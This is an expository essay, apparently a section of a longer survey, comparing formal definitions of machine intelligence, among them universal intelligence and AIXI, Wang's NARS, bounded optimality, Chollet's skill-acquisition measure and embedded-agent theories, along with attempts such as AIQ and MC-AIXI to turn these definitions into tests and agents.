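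Some prefer to start from decision theory, which first discards any option that never does better than another and sometimes does worse. Beyond that, they say, there are reasonable ways to choose but no single best one. This approach doesn't rank agents over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal in that class, so the first step eliminates none of them. Comparing worst cases doesn't help either, since some environments give no reward to any agent. A ranking requires weights on the environments or some other additional assumption.

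Part of the case for giving simpler environments more weight is a counting argument. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, so if the total weight is finite, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. Hibbard considers this inevitable, though he sees a reason to give complex environments more weight. He says Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, whereas the programs in this measure are the questions, and harder questions arguably deserve more weight. The counting argument holds whatever the world is like, but it doesn't determine how quickly the weights must fall or how to order the first thousand environments, which could have most of the weight.

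The best defence of the razor itself doesn't assume that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski quote the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who offers such an argument from statistical learning theory. There are few simple hypotheses, so it is unlikely that one of them will fit the data by accident. Suppose someone tries to predict 20 coin tosses that have no pattern. A given rule has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. There are about 1,000 rules of 10 bits, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in a thousand. But there are about a billion rules of 30 bits, and roughly 1,000 will fit perfectly by luck. So if a 10-bit rule fits, there is good reason to trust it on the next toss. If the truth is complicated, a learner who tries only simple rules will usually find that none of them fits.

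This is a good reason for a learner to prefer simple hypotheses if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't apply to people who refuse to answer surveys or to actions an agent has never tried. It also doesn't establish which environments an agent should be good at. Weighting environments by simplicity seems a reasonable default when someone has no idea where an agent will work, but people who build machines usually know a good deal about that.

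### Narrowing the set

Ben Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence (2010) lets the user supply that knowledge. It replaces the universal prior with a weighting for environments and another for the goals an agent might have in each. The agent's score is its average success over both. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber relate this to restricting Legg and Hutter's sum to one domain, such as the tasks at which humans excel.

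The advantage is that the score reflects what a particular user wants. A warehouse company could give most of the weight to warehouses and, within them, value safety above speed. But the proposal assumes that someone can supply sensible weights. It also doesn't require the weights to be spread over many kinds of environment, so a chess club could choose weights that favour Deep Blue, just as Hibbard's construction can.

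The weights could also be based on evolution. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which fills environments with other agents that have survived selection. Agents that do well are more likely to appear in later environments, so over time an agent meets more capable rivals and partners.

The evolutionary proposal gives social abilities more weight than the universal prior does. Genewein and colleagues note that the universal measure includes social life because it covers all computable tasks, including every cooperative one. But an environment that contains another capable agent generally needs a long program, so it gets very little weight. The evolutionary proposal corrects this on the assumption that an agent's ability to survive among competitors is a good guide to its intelligence. That ability may be a better guide to intelligence than to usefulness.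 Goldfeder and colleagues point out that people inherited habits of thought that served their ancestors well but often mislead them in modern settings, for instance about statistics. They expect specialised machines to be particularly valuable where evolution left people weak.

Schaul and colleagues would limit the set to games, which they define broadly as systems of rules in which an agent's actions can influence outcomes that have different numerical values. Games are convenient because they are easy to score and commercial developers have already produced and tuned a huge number of them. A tester would write games in a game description language and draw a random sample, with simpler games more likely to appear. The agent's average result would estimate its score over the whole set, and the estimate would improve as the sample grew.

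Schaul and colleagues also count an environment's running time as part of its complexity. They add the logarithm of the time to the length of the description, so a 20-bit game that takes about 1,000 steps to run counts as 30 bits, and one that takes a million steps counts as 40. This keeps a short program that runs for centuries from dominating the measure.

Schaul and colleagues accept that any such restriction introduces a bias, in this case towards what people find interesting to play. Human designers usually make games that a human can win with some practice, and people would not buy one that worked like the 30-switch panel. The proposal therefore assumes that skill at games indicates skill elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues caution that researchers once expected serious progress in chess to produce techniques useful for real-world problems, and it mostly didn't. A large sample of different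 games is better evidence than chess alone, but it may still not show how well a system performs outside games.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". One way is to give all other tasks zero weight. A pointless game then can't raise an agent's score, but they warn that this would invalidate many of the results that show AIXI is optimal.

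Using the same list to form the agent's beliefs is also dangerous in practice. If the people who wrote the list never thought of a new kind of epidemic, the agent would give it a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. If one broke out, the agent would keep explaining it as something else. Future interests are especially hard to predict. Someone who compiled such a list in 1900 would not have included finding errors in software.

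The other way is a soft weight, which reduces the influence of irrelevant tasks without excluding them. For example, each environment's weight could be multiplied by a relevance factor between 1/1,000 and 1. Even the least relevant environment would then lose no more weight than if its program were ten bits longer. Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error would rise by only about 3.5, so a predictor could still learn in an environment that nobody had expected to matter. A soft weight is therefore the safer choice for an agent's beliefs. In a measure of intelligence, however, it can reverse the ranking of two agents, just as a change of reference machine can. It also assumes that someone can assign the relevance factors.

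### What relevance adds to the formula

All these proposals require somebody to decide what is relevant. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond the human domain only if they are useful, to exclude an infinite number of useless ones, but they admit that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria and consider the choice largely separate from their argument.

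The weighting of tasks may be separate from the argument that human intelligence isn't general, but it affects the proposed goal of adaptability. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 2 days and needs 20 days to learn how to care for a frail person at home, while another needs 5 days for each. If economic value sets the weights, bookkeeping might count for 90 per cent, because families do much of the care without pay. The first system then takes 3.8 days on average and the second takes 5, so the first is more adaptable. If people agree that the two jobs matter equally, the same systems average 11 days and 5, so the second is more adaptable.

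Keeping every computable environment doesn't avoid this kind of decision. Under the universal prior, the game that rewards an agent for alternating between up and down gets far more weight than nursing, because its program is far shorter. This weighting is defensible in a measure of how well an agent learns when it knows nothing about its surroundings. But a group that adopts the same weights as its target has decided, perhaps without meaning to, that it would give up a lot of competence at nursing for a little more at trivial games.

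Few people would accept that exchange, and even the theory's founders don't use the weights literally. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks "of human interest and activity". They use the universal score as a guide to what happens as the class of relevant tasks grows. The theory can help with that, because a proof that an agent does best under given weights holds whether the weights came from program lengths, wages or a vote. But two groups could accept all the same proofs and still build different machines if only one of them counted unpaid care as a task that matters.

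## Definitions for agents with limited resources

People who agree on which tasks matter may still disagree about how long a machine should take to do them. In Legg and Hutter's theory, the environment waits for each action, so a program that computes for a thousand years before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves after computing for a second. The agent is also separate from the environment, which can send it observations and rewards but can't slow it down, damage it or rewrite its program. No real machine has these advantages. Critics object that AIXI is therefore different in kind from any machine people could build, and a misleading model for one.

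Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition and decided against it. In a passage that Wang quotes, they call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, whether stated or implied. Ordinary usage supports both sides, so it can't settle the disagreement. But builders still have to consider time, because some correct answers, such as a medical diagnosis, can be useless if they come too late.

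### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang's working definition of intelligence is the capacity of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment while ...". He explains "insufficient" through three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to ration its speed and memory. It works in real time, meaning new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline or at least some urgency. It is also open, meaning its tasks can be about anything and new information may contradict its existing beliefs. A paramedic with one pair of hands, a radio that may go off at any moment and a patient with unfamiliar symptoms meets all three conditions. The conditions apply to her situation as a whole, so she meets them even though some of her tasks will be easy.

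For Wang, a system "adapts" when it uses its past experience to predict the future and to divide its limited time, even if the attempt fails. If a shopkeeper orders extra umbrellas after three wet summers and the fourth is dry, the order was still adaptive, because it made sense given the shopkeeper's experience. The opposite of intelligence, on this definition, is "having a constant and invariant ability", as an instinct or an ordinary computer program does, no matter how many problems that ability solves.

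A builder who adopts this definition would make a system with few built-in skills and a general way of acquiring them. Wang's own attempt is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Its programmers supply a grammar, rules of inference and a way to divide attention, while nearly all its beliefs and skills come from experience. NARS keeps track of the evidence for each belief, so it can treat a rule that held in 9 cases out of 10 differently from one that held in 900 out of 1,000. It divides its time among competing tasks according to their priority. It may answer the same question differently a day later because it has learned more or is busier. Wang advises against using NARS for any problem that an engineer already knows how to solve efficiently.

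AIXI relies on exhaustive search, which Wang doesn't count as intelligent. He also objects that an agent in Hutter's theory can change its rewards but not its environment. That isn't quite fair. An environment in this theory is a rule that covers every possible history, so the agent can't change the rule, but its actions can have lasting effects. For example, it could burn down a house and find it gone in all later rounds.

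In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) objects that Wang's definition can't be understood on its own. A reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" means, and "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, tasks or problems. Stone concludes that the definition falls short on exactness, one of the four requirements Wang took from Carnap.

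Wang says that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. A system could do better on one of these and worse on another, and his definition gives no way to calculate which system is then more intelligent. Wang accepts this because he thinks comparisons of intelligence may leave some pairs unranked.

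Stone prefers to define the whole field, as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act but usually work quite differently. He wants many working definitions to coexist, and he denies that AI is one thing to build. That may be good advice for a field, but a single project still needs a goal, and Wang's definition at least gives it a way to decide which designs to reject.

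Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of Wang's definition but think it may leave out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever lacks what it needs. Honeybees come close when they navigate. They use landmarks and the sun's position, rely on polarised light when the sky is overcast, and keep track of their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly with the unexpected, like a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably get dressed or find food. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, because few of us could feed or shelter ourselves without other people's knowledge and tools.

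Wang could reasonably reply that the composer does work with insufficient knowledge, though only in music, because nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony. The expert is a harder case. Wang could say that the expert's intelligence lay in acquiring all that knowledge, but then an identical expert built with the same knowledge would have no intelligence.

Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving task complexity and success a larger part in the definition. A builder probably needs this change, because Wang counts attempts. A system that adjusts sensibly but fails every time would qualify as intelligent, and few people would pay for it. But if success counts, someone again has to decide which tasks the system should succeed at.

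### Russell: the best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell's *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997) compares four possible definitions of intelligence. A game of chess with three minutes per move illustrates how they differ.

| Notion | What it requires | In the chess game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect rationality | The most successful action that the available information allows, at every moment | The best move, with no time lost in working it out |
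| Calculative rationality | A program that would eventually find the action that was best when it started | Shannon's perfect player, still on its first move after 10⁹⁰ years |
| Metalevel rationality | The best choice of what to think about and for how long, as well as of what to do | Ten more seconds of search only if the likely improvement is worth the time |
| Bounded optimality | The program that does best on a given machine in given environments | Whichever program wins most often on this computer with this clock |

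No physical machine can be perfectly rational in a game like chess, because calculation takes time. Calculative rationality, the ability to eventually compute the choice that was best at the start, is possible but often useless, since the answer may come too late. Metalevel rationality takes into account the time spent thinking, but deciding what to think about also takes time, so the same problem applies to that decision.

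Bounded optimality avoids this by judging whole programs. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe it as the solution to an optimisation problem whose constraints come from the machine and its task environment. In symbols, the best program is

l\* = the l in L that maximises V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, L is the set of programs it can hold, E is the class of environments, and V is the expected success of M when it runs program l in those environments.

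Some program always attains this standard. A machine with room for a 1,000-bit program can hold only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, and because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the highest expected success. Perfect rationality, by contrast, specifies what the agent should do in each situation, and there may be no program that can do all of that on the machine.

Which program is best depends on the computer it runs on. Suppose chess programs have three minutes for each move. A careful program would win 90 per cent of its games if it could finish its calculations, but it needs four minutes a move. A rough one needs one minute and wins half its games. The careful program loses every game on time, so the rough one is better. On a computer twice as fast, the careful program needs only two minutes a move and becomes the better choice.

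Bounded optimality could use Legg and Hutter's weighted environments as E, provided that the environments keep changing while the agent computes. The target would then be the highest-scoring program that a particular machine can run in time. This would keep the universal measure but no longer compare real programs with an agent that no machine could run.

One objection is that knowing the best program exists doesn't help anyone find it, since nobody could test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. In the conversation *Defining Intelligence*, Russell replies that researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments and solve the problem there. Russell and Subramanian did this for a simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They also proposed a weaker goal, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this goal if, on a machine better by some constant factor, it does at least as well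 as the best program does on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough.

The weaker goal can be met even when the deadline is unknown. Suppose a program gives better answers the longer it runs, but its running time must be set in advance. One can run it for 1 second, then start again for 2, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. The runs up to 16 seconds take 31 seconds in total, so if the deadline turns out to be 60 seconds, the 32-second run will still have 3 seconds to go and the machine will have to use the 16-second answer. A machine four times as fast would have finished a run equivalent to 64 seconds on the original. It would therefore do at least as well as the original would have done if given the deadline at the start.

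Wang has a different objection, that NARS can't solve problems by selecting one program from a given set because it must build a new procedure for each problem under unpredictable time pressure. Wang seems to mistake who does the selecting. In Russell's definition, the designer's choice of program determines whether the agent is optimal, and the agent need not search through any programs. NARS is itself a program, and improvising procedures is part of what it does. It could be the best program for some machine in an unpredictable environment.

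Bounded optimality works less well as a definition of "intelligent". A thermostat may run the best possible program for its chip, and a sorting program may be the best possible one for sorting. A definition that excludes them must require a broad class of environments and measure how much the program achieves, as well as whether another program could achieve more.

### Chollet: the cost of acquiring a skill

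The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to take account of what a skill cost the system that has it. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy as much of it as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. For a single task, the core of his formula is

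value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The score is an average over all tasks in the chosen scope and, within each task, over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill.

Chollet measures most of these parts by program length, using the shortest program that performs each task at the required level. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, so repeating what it already knows adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the shortest solution to the training examples doesn't provide. If that solution handles the final test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. The person using the measure assigns a weight for the value of the skill.

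Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and a value of 1. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second started with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Someone who only needs this task done might not care which system they use, but Chollet would expect the first to do better when the task changes.

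A builder who follows Chollet would make a system that writes a program for each new task after seeing a few examples. It would start with roughly the knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that other agents have goals. ARC, the puzzles he designed to test this ability, assumes the same basic knowledge.

Chollet's formula has one main weakness for machines with limited resources: it leaves out computation. It limits a system's knowledge and experience but not its computing time. A program that tries every possible solution might need very few examples and so look highly efficient, even if it took a trillion years. Chollet acknowledged that one could also measure efficiency in computing time, energy or risk. Adding these measures would answer the objection, but someone would have to decide how many seconds of computation equal one bit of experience. Like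 Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's is incomputable and depends on a reference machine.

Another objection is that the formula penalizes a system for what it already knows. A medical program that already knows its job may score lower than a novice that learns quickly, although a hospital would rather have the program. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence answers this objection as a matter of definition, but whether the hospital should want intelligence in his sense depends on how often its work changes.

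### AIXI and worlds that contain it

Wang, Russell and Chollet all limit the agent's resources, but none of their definitions requires the agent to be part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but whose mind works the same way whatever happens in the game. Events in the world can change how a robot's computer works, because it can overheat or someone can edit its program. The robot may also meet another robot running the same program.

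AIXI can't accurately represent a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses include the computable environments and some others whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, with estimates that keep rising towards the true value. The universal mixture that AIXI uses for prediction belongs to this wider class, but AIXI's decisions don't, because choosing an action requires finding which of several values is highest, and rising estimates may never reveal that. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include an environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it.

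In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent's predictions converge on the truth if its prior gives some weight, however little, to the true environment. Economists call this condition a grain of truth. The result holds even if the environment keeps changing because other agents are learning too. When two AIXIs meet, neither has a grain of truth about the other, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will predict each other well, though they still might.

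Adding the missing hypothesis can't fix this. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might follow, and each works out the best response to the whole list. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, their own best response may change to one that isn't on the first player's list, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists.

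### Orseau and Ring: an agent that its environment computes

The most drastic response is to give up the boundary between agent and environment, as Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring did in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which builds on both Legg's measure and Russell's. In outline, their definition covers every string of bits that fits within a memory limit. If a string were placed in the environment, the environment's laws would determine what happened to its bits, as they determine everything else. A utility function rates the resulting history. The most intelligent agent is the string with the highest expected rating across the environments that might be the real one.

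This definition needs no separate rule about time, because the environment computes the agent only as fast as its laws allow. It treats damage and reprogramming as further changes that can happen to the agent's bits. A builder who adopted it would look for the best program to switch on, given uncertainty about the world. That program might protect itself or soon rewrite itself completely.

Wyeth and Hutter agree that the definition seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they think it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. After the first moment, the theory doesn't identify which bits are still the agent. A string that destroyed itself at once but happened to set off a chain of events with a high rating would still get credit for everything that followed.

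Averaging over many environments partly addresses this problem, because a lucky accident in one world probably won't happen in most others. The definition also matches an engineer's position, since an engineer chooses what to load into the machine and physics determines what happens next. It is therefore a more realistic target than the Legg-Hutter score, but it gives even less guidance on how to design the agent.

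### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter kept more of AIXI. They studied the most direct change, which is to treat the agent's actions and observations as one long sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff's method. They call the resulting agent Joint AIXI. In one simple environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the reward equals that bit. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds, but Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's predictions never converge to the reward matching the action.

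The result is less damaging than it sounds. No computer could produce such a sequence, and Joint AIXI itself might never choose one. The predictor's probabilities can also add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether it also learns random environments is an open question.

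Researchers at MIRI had already found a more thorough solution, the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query the oracle about itself, with p set at 1/2, and output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

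With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can consider worlds that contain agents as capable as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this agent, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. In their view, the agent's serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that treats itself as part of what it predicts. They replace environments with universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent starts with a universal prior over universes and updates it on its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about other agents.

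The prior gives far more weight to a universe with two copies of an agent than to one with two unrelated agents whose programs are the same length, because the copies take fewer bits to describe. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, two copies need only slightly more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated agents of that length need about 2,000.

The prisoner's dilemma shows this effect. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so an ordinary AIXI-style agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect. But an agent that thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 5(1 − p) + p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies that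 recognise each other as copies therefore cooperate, and get 3 each instead of 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. An agent that cooperates learns something about its copy but doesn't cause the copy to do anything, and defenders of causal decision theory say that only an action's consequences should count. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory instead, partly because it permits this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models also estimate which things usually occur together. Those are good reasons to study such agents, but they won't persuade someone who thinks it is a mistake for the copies to cooperate.

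The 2025 framework repairs the embedding problem in the sense that its agents have a grain of truth about themselves and one another. With reflective oracles, the agents can plan without limit, but programs that never produce an answer can add arbitrary amounts to the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues designed another oracle that excludes those programs, but it requires every agent to share the same prior, and each agent can look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

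Meulemans and colleagues also leave methods for active exploration to future work, so an agent with a dogmatic belief in catastrophe may still never test it. Their framework answers the half of the original objection about standing outside the world, but it puts no realistic limit on computation, so it doesn't make a brute-force searcher any more practical.

### Four machines under five definitions

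The machines below illustrate the differences. The gigantic lookup table copies AIXI's actions for a very long time. The brute-force searcher tries every hypothesis and every plan up to some large limit. The fast learner knows little at first but needs few examples. The trained model has many skills but retains nothing from new experience. A language model that adjusts to examples in its prompt doesn't quite fit this last description, because its behaviour changes during use even if its internal settings stay fixed.

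Wang explicitly rejects exhaustive search and fixed ability. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and several depend on the choice of tasks or environments.

| Machine | Legg-Hutter score | Wang | Russell's bounded optimality | Chollet | Orseau and Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | Close to the maximum | Not intelligent, because its ability is fixed | Not a candidate, because no machine could hold it | Low, because it starts with the answers | Not a candidate, because it exceeds any realistic memory limit |
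| Brute-force searcher | High, because the environment waits | Not intelligent, because it relies on having enough time to try everything | Fails on all but very small problems | High if it needs few examples, because computation is free | Low, because the world moves on while it calculates |
| Fast learner with little knowledge | High if it soon masters simple environments | Intelligent if it also copes with deadlines and new kinds of task | Best only where tasks vary too much for ready-made skills | High | High if it survives long enough to learn |
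| Trained model that no longer learns | Depends on how well its skills cover the simpler environments | Not intelligent, however skilful | Possibly the best where tasks resemble its training | Low, because it acquires no new skills | High only while the world resembles its training |

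## What happened when definitions were used as tests and designs

The verdicts in the last table are mostly inferences from definitions. Researchers have also turned definitions into tests and scored a few real agents. Others have tried to build an agent or a predictor from the theory.

### Random programs as a test

In 2011 Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The main obstacle was weighting the environments, because the weights depend on complexity and nobody can compute the complexity of every environment. Even approximations take a lot of computation. One earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

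Legg and Veness avoided the problem by generating programs from random bits and using each program as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program. Short programs therefore get their extra weight by appearing more often, and an agent's score is simply its average reward over the sample.

Legg and Veness used a version of BF, a language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. In each round, the environment's program reads the agent's latest actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They allowed 1,000 steps of computation per round and threw out the roughly 10 per cent of programs that took longer. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

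In an important departure from the definition, Legg and Veness's test drops the requirement that total reward stay below 1, because nobody can tell whether a random program will meet it. They instead stopped each trial after a fixed number of rounds.

They tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. an agent that usually takes the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations
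3. basic Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation
4. Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives
5. a similar learner that adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI.

The results each came from 10,000 samples, except those for MC-AIXI, which takes much longer to run. The error bars showed approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals.

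In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short trials, but failed. So the top ranking depended partly on trial length, which the testers had to choose.

AIQ did provide some guidance for design. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Letting it use more of the past to make predictions seemed to stop helping beyond a fairly modest length, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

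Legg and Veness were encouraged that the agents finished in the order they expected, while acknowledging that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. The result is reassuring, but the order was easy to predict, since each of the first five agents is more elaborate than the one before. They also looked at some of the environments and found those with programs under five symbols dull. By about 30 symbols, they could not understand many of the environments, which makes it hard to know what skill in them is worth.

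### The same exercises for people and a program

Legg and Veness tested only programs. The anYnt project set out to build a test that could measure people, animals and machines on one scale. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same exercises to a Q-learning program and 20 students and staff from a university department.

Each exercise takes place on a set of three to nine cells, with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around by repeating the same sequence of moves. Good leaves a reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a penalty. The player can see both but doesn't know which is which, and does best by working out the pattern and following Good. For human players, the researchers used coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have revealed which character it was. A full test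 had seven exercises and 350 moves, which they expected to take about 20 minutes.

Scores could range from −1 to 1, and a random player would average 0. The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, since a gap at least this large would occur about half the time if people and the program were equally good (p = 0.506). Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, so the researchers' measure of complexity was related to difficulty.

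Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so when their test placed it level with university staff, they concluded that the test was missing something. Some of the conditions also favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on random environments of the same general kind and chosen the best. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and that each exercise was independent, so people couldn't apply what they had learned in one exercise to the next.

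In their 2011 paper, the researchers also blamed the universal prior, which they said gives so much weight to simple patterns that it leaves little room for rich interaction. They thought a better test would favour environments that reward social ability and knowledge built up over time. Legg and Veness objected that the test departed significantly from the Legg-Hutter measure, because its exercises did not come from random programs on a universal machine. They suspected that the random patterns suited an algorithm better than a person. The objection is fair, but it gives little reason to expect people to do better on AIQ, where the testers found many of the environments incomprehensible.

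Both teams judged their test by whether it ranked agents as they expected. This is reasonable early on, just as a thermometer in Paris that reads higher in January than in July is probably broken. But if every surprising result counts against the test, the test can never show that people were wrong about which agents are intelligent.

The anYnt researchers had seen a similar problem before. Scores on an earlier test built from letter sequences had agreed well with people's IQ scores, but other researchers then showed that a fairly simple program could do well on ordinary IQ tests. A test that ranks people sensibly, or one that ranks machines sensibly, may still be unable to compare a person with a machine. The group later studied social settings. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) put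 several learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive tasks inspired by the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

### An approximation of AIXI that plays games

MC-AIXI, the top scorer on AIQ, is also the clearest case of a design that started from the definition. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced each half of AIXI with an approximation that a computer could run.

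AIXI predicts by considering every computable environment. MC-AIXI considers only rules that predict the next bit from recent bits, up to a maximum of between 32 and 96 depending on the game. One rule might use only the last bit, and another might use the last three. There are far too many rules to check separately, but an existing method called context tree weighting can average them all efficiently. It gives more weight to simpler rules, so MC-AIXI still applies Occam's razor, but to a much smaller set of hypotheses than AIXI does.

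AIXI plans by working through every possible future. MC-AIXI samples some of them, typically a few hundred or a few thousand before each move, and concentrates on the moves that look promising. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers were already using for the board game Go.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules, giving it only bits that stood for observations and rewards. In one game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and finding the gold earns 10. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to about 97 per cent, and opening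 that door gains about 6.7 points on average. The agent had to learn from experience that listening was useful.

With enough experience and planning time, its results were close to optimal in eight of the games. These are five of them.

| Game | Moves of experience | Planning time per move | Average reward per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds | 1.12 |
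| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 |

The best possible average at Kuhn poker against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent had essentially mastered the game. It also did at least as well as two other learning programs in every game where Veness and colleagues compared them. But it learned slowly, with half a million moves of practice at noughts and crosses against an opponent that played at random.

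The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent didn't know the maze's layout and could detect only the walls around it, ghosts and food in a straight line, and the smell of food nearby. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are briefly vulnerable. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score was still improving with more experience and more planning.

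Veness and colleagues presented this as the first demonstration that AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm, and it is good evidence for that. But people had to supply some things that AIXI would have worked out itself, such as how far ahead to plan in each game, which ranged from 2 moves in poker to 12 in a grid maze. AIXI also calculates when exploring is worthwhile, but this was too slow to compute, so MC-AIXI explored by acting at random. In Pacman, almost all its early moves were random.

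The agent's other main limitation was the small set of rules it used for prediction. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They suggested adding richer kinds of rules, but other researchers made much faster progress on images and sound with neural networks.

### Training a network to be a universal predictor

Fifteen years later, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, used neural networks to approximate the prediction half of the theory. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it.

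A simple example shows why this might work. Suppose half of the training sequences are all zeros and the other half come from a fair coin. After three zeros in a row, the odds are 8 to 1 that the sequence is all zeros, so the probability that the next symbol is zero is 17/18, or about 94 per cent. A network that gives any other figure will do worse on average. Training therefore pushes the network towards 17/18, even though nobody has programmed it to compare hypotheses. If the training sequences come from random programs, the best possible network would weigh all the programs that fit the data so far, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

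In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. Most random programs are boring, so they made some instructions more likely than others, which increased the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that, under mild conditions, this kind of adjustment still gives a universal prior, but for a different reference machine.

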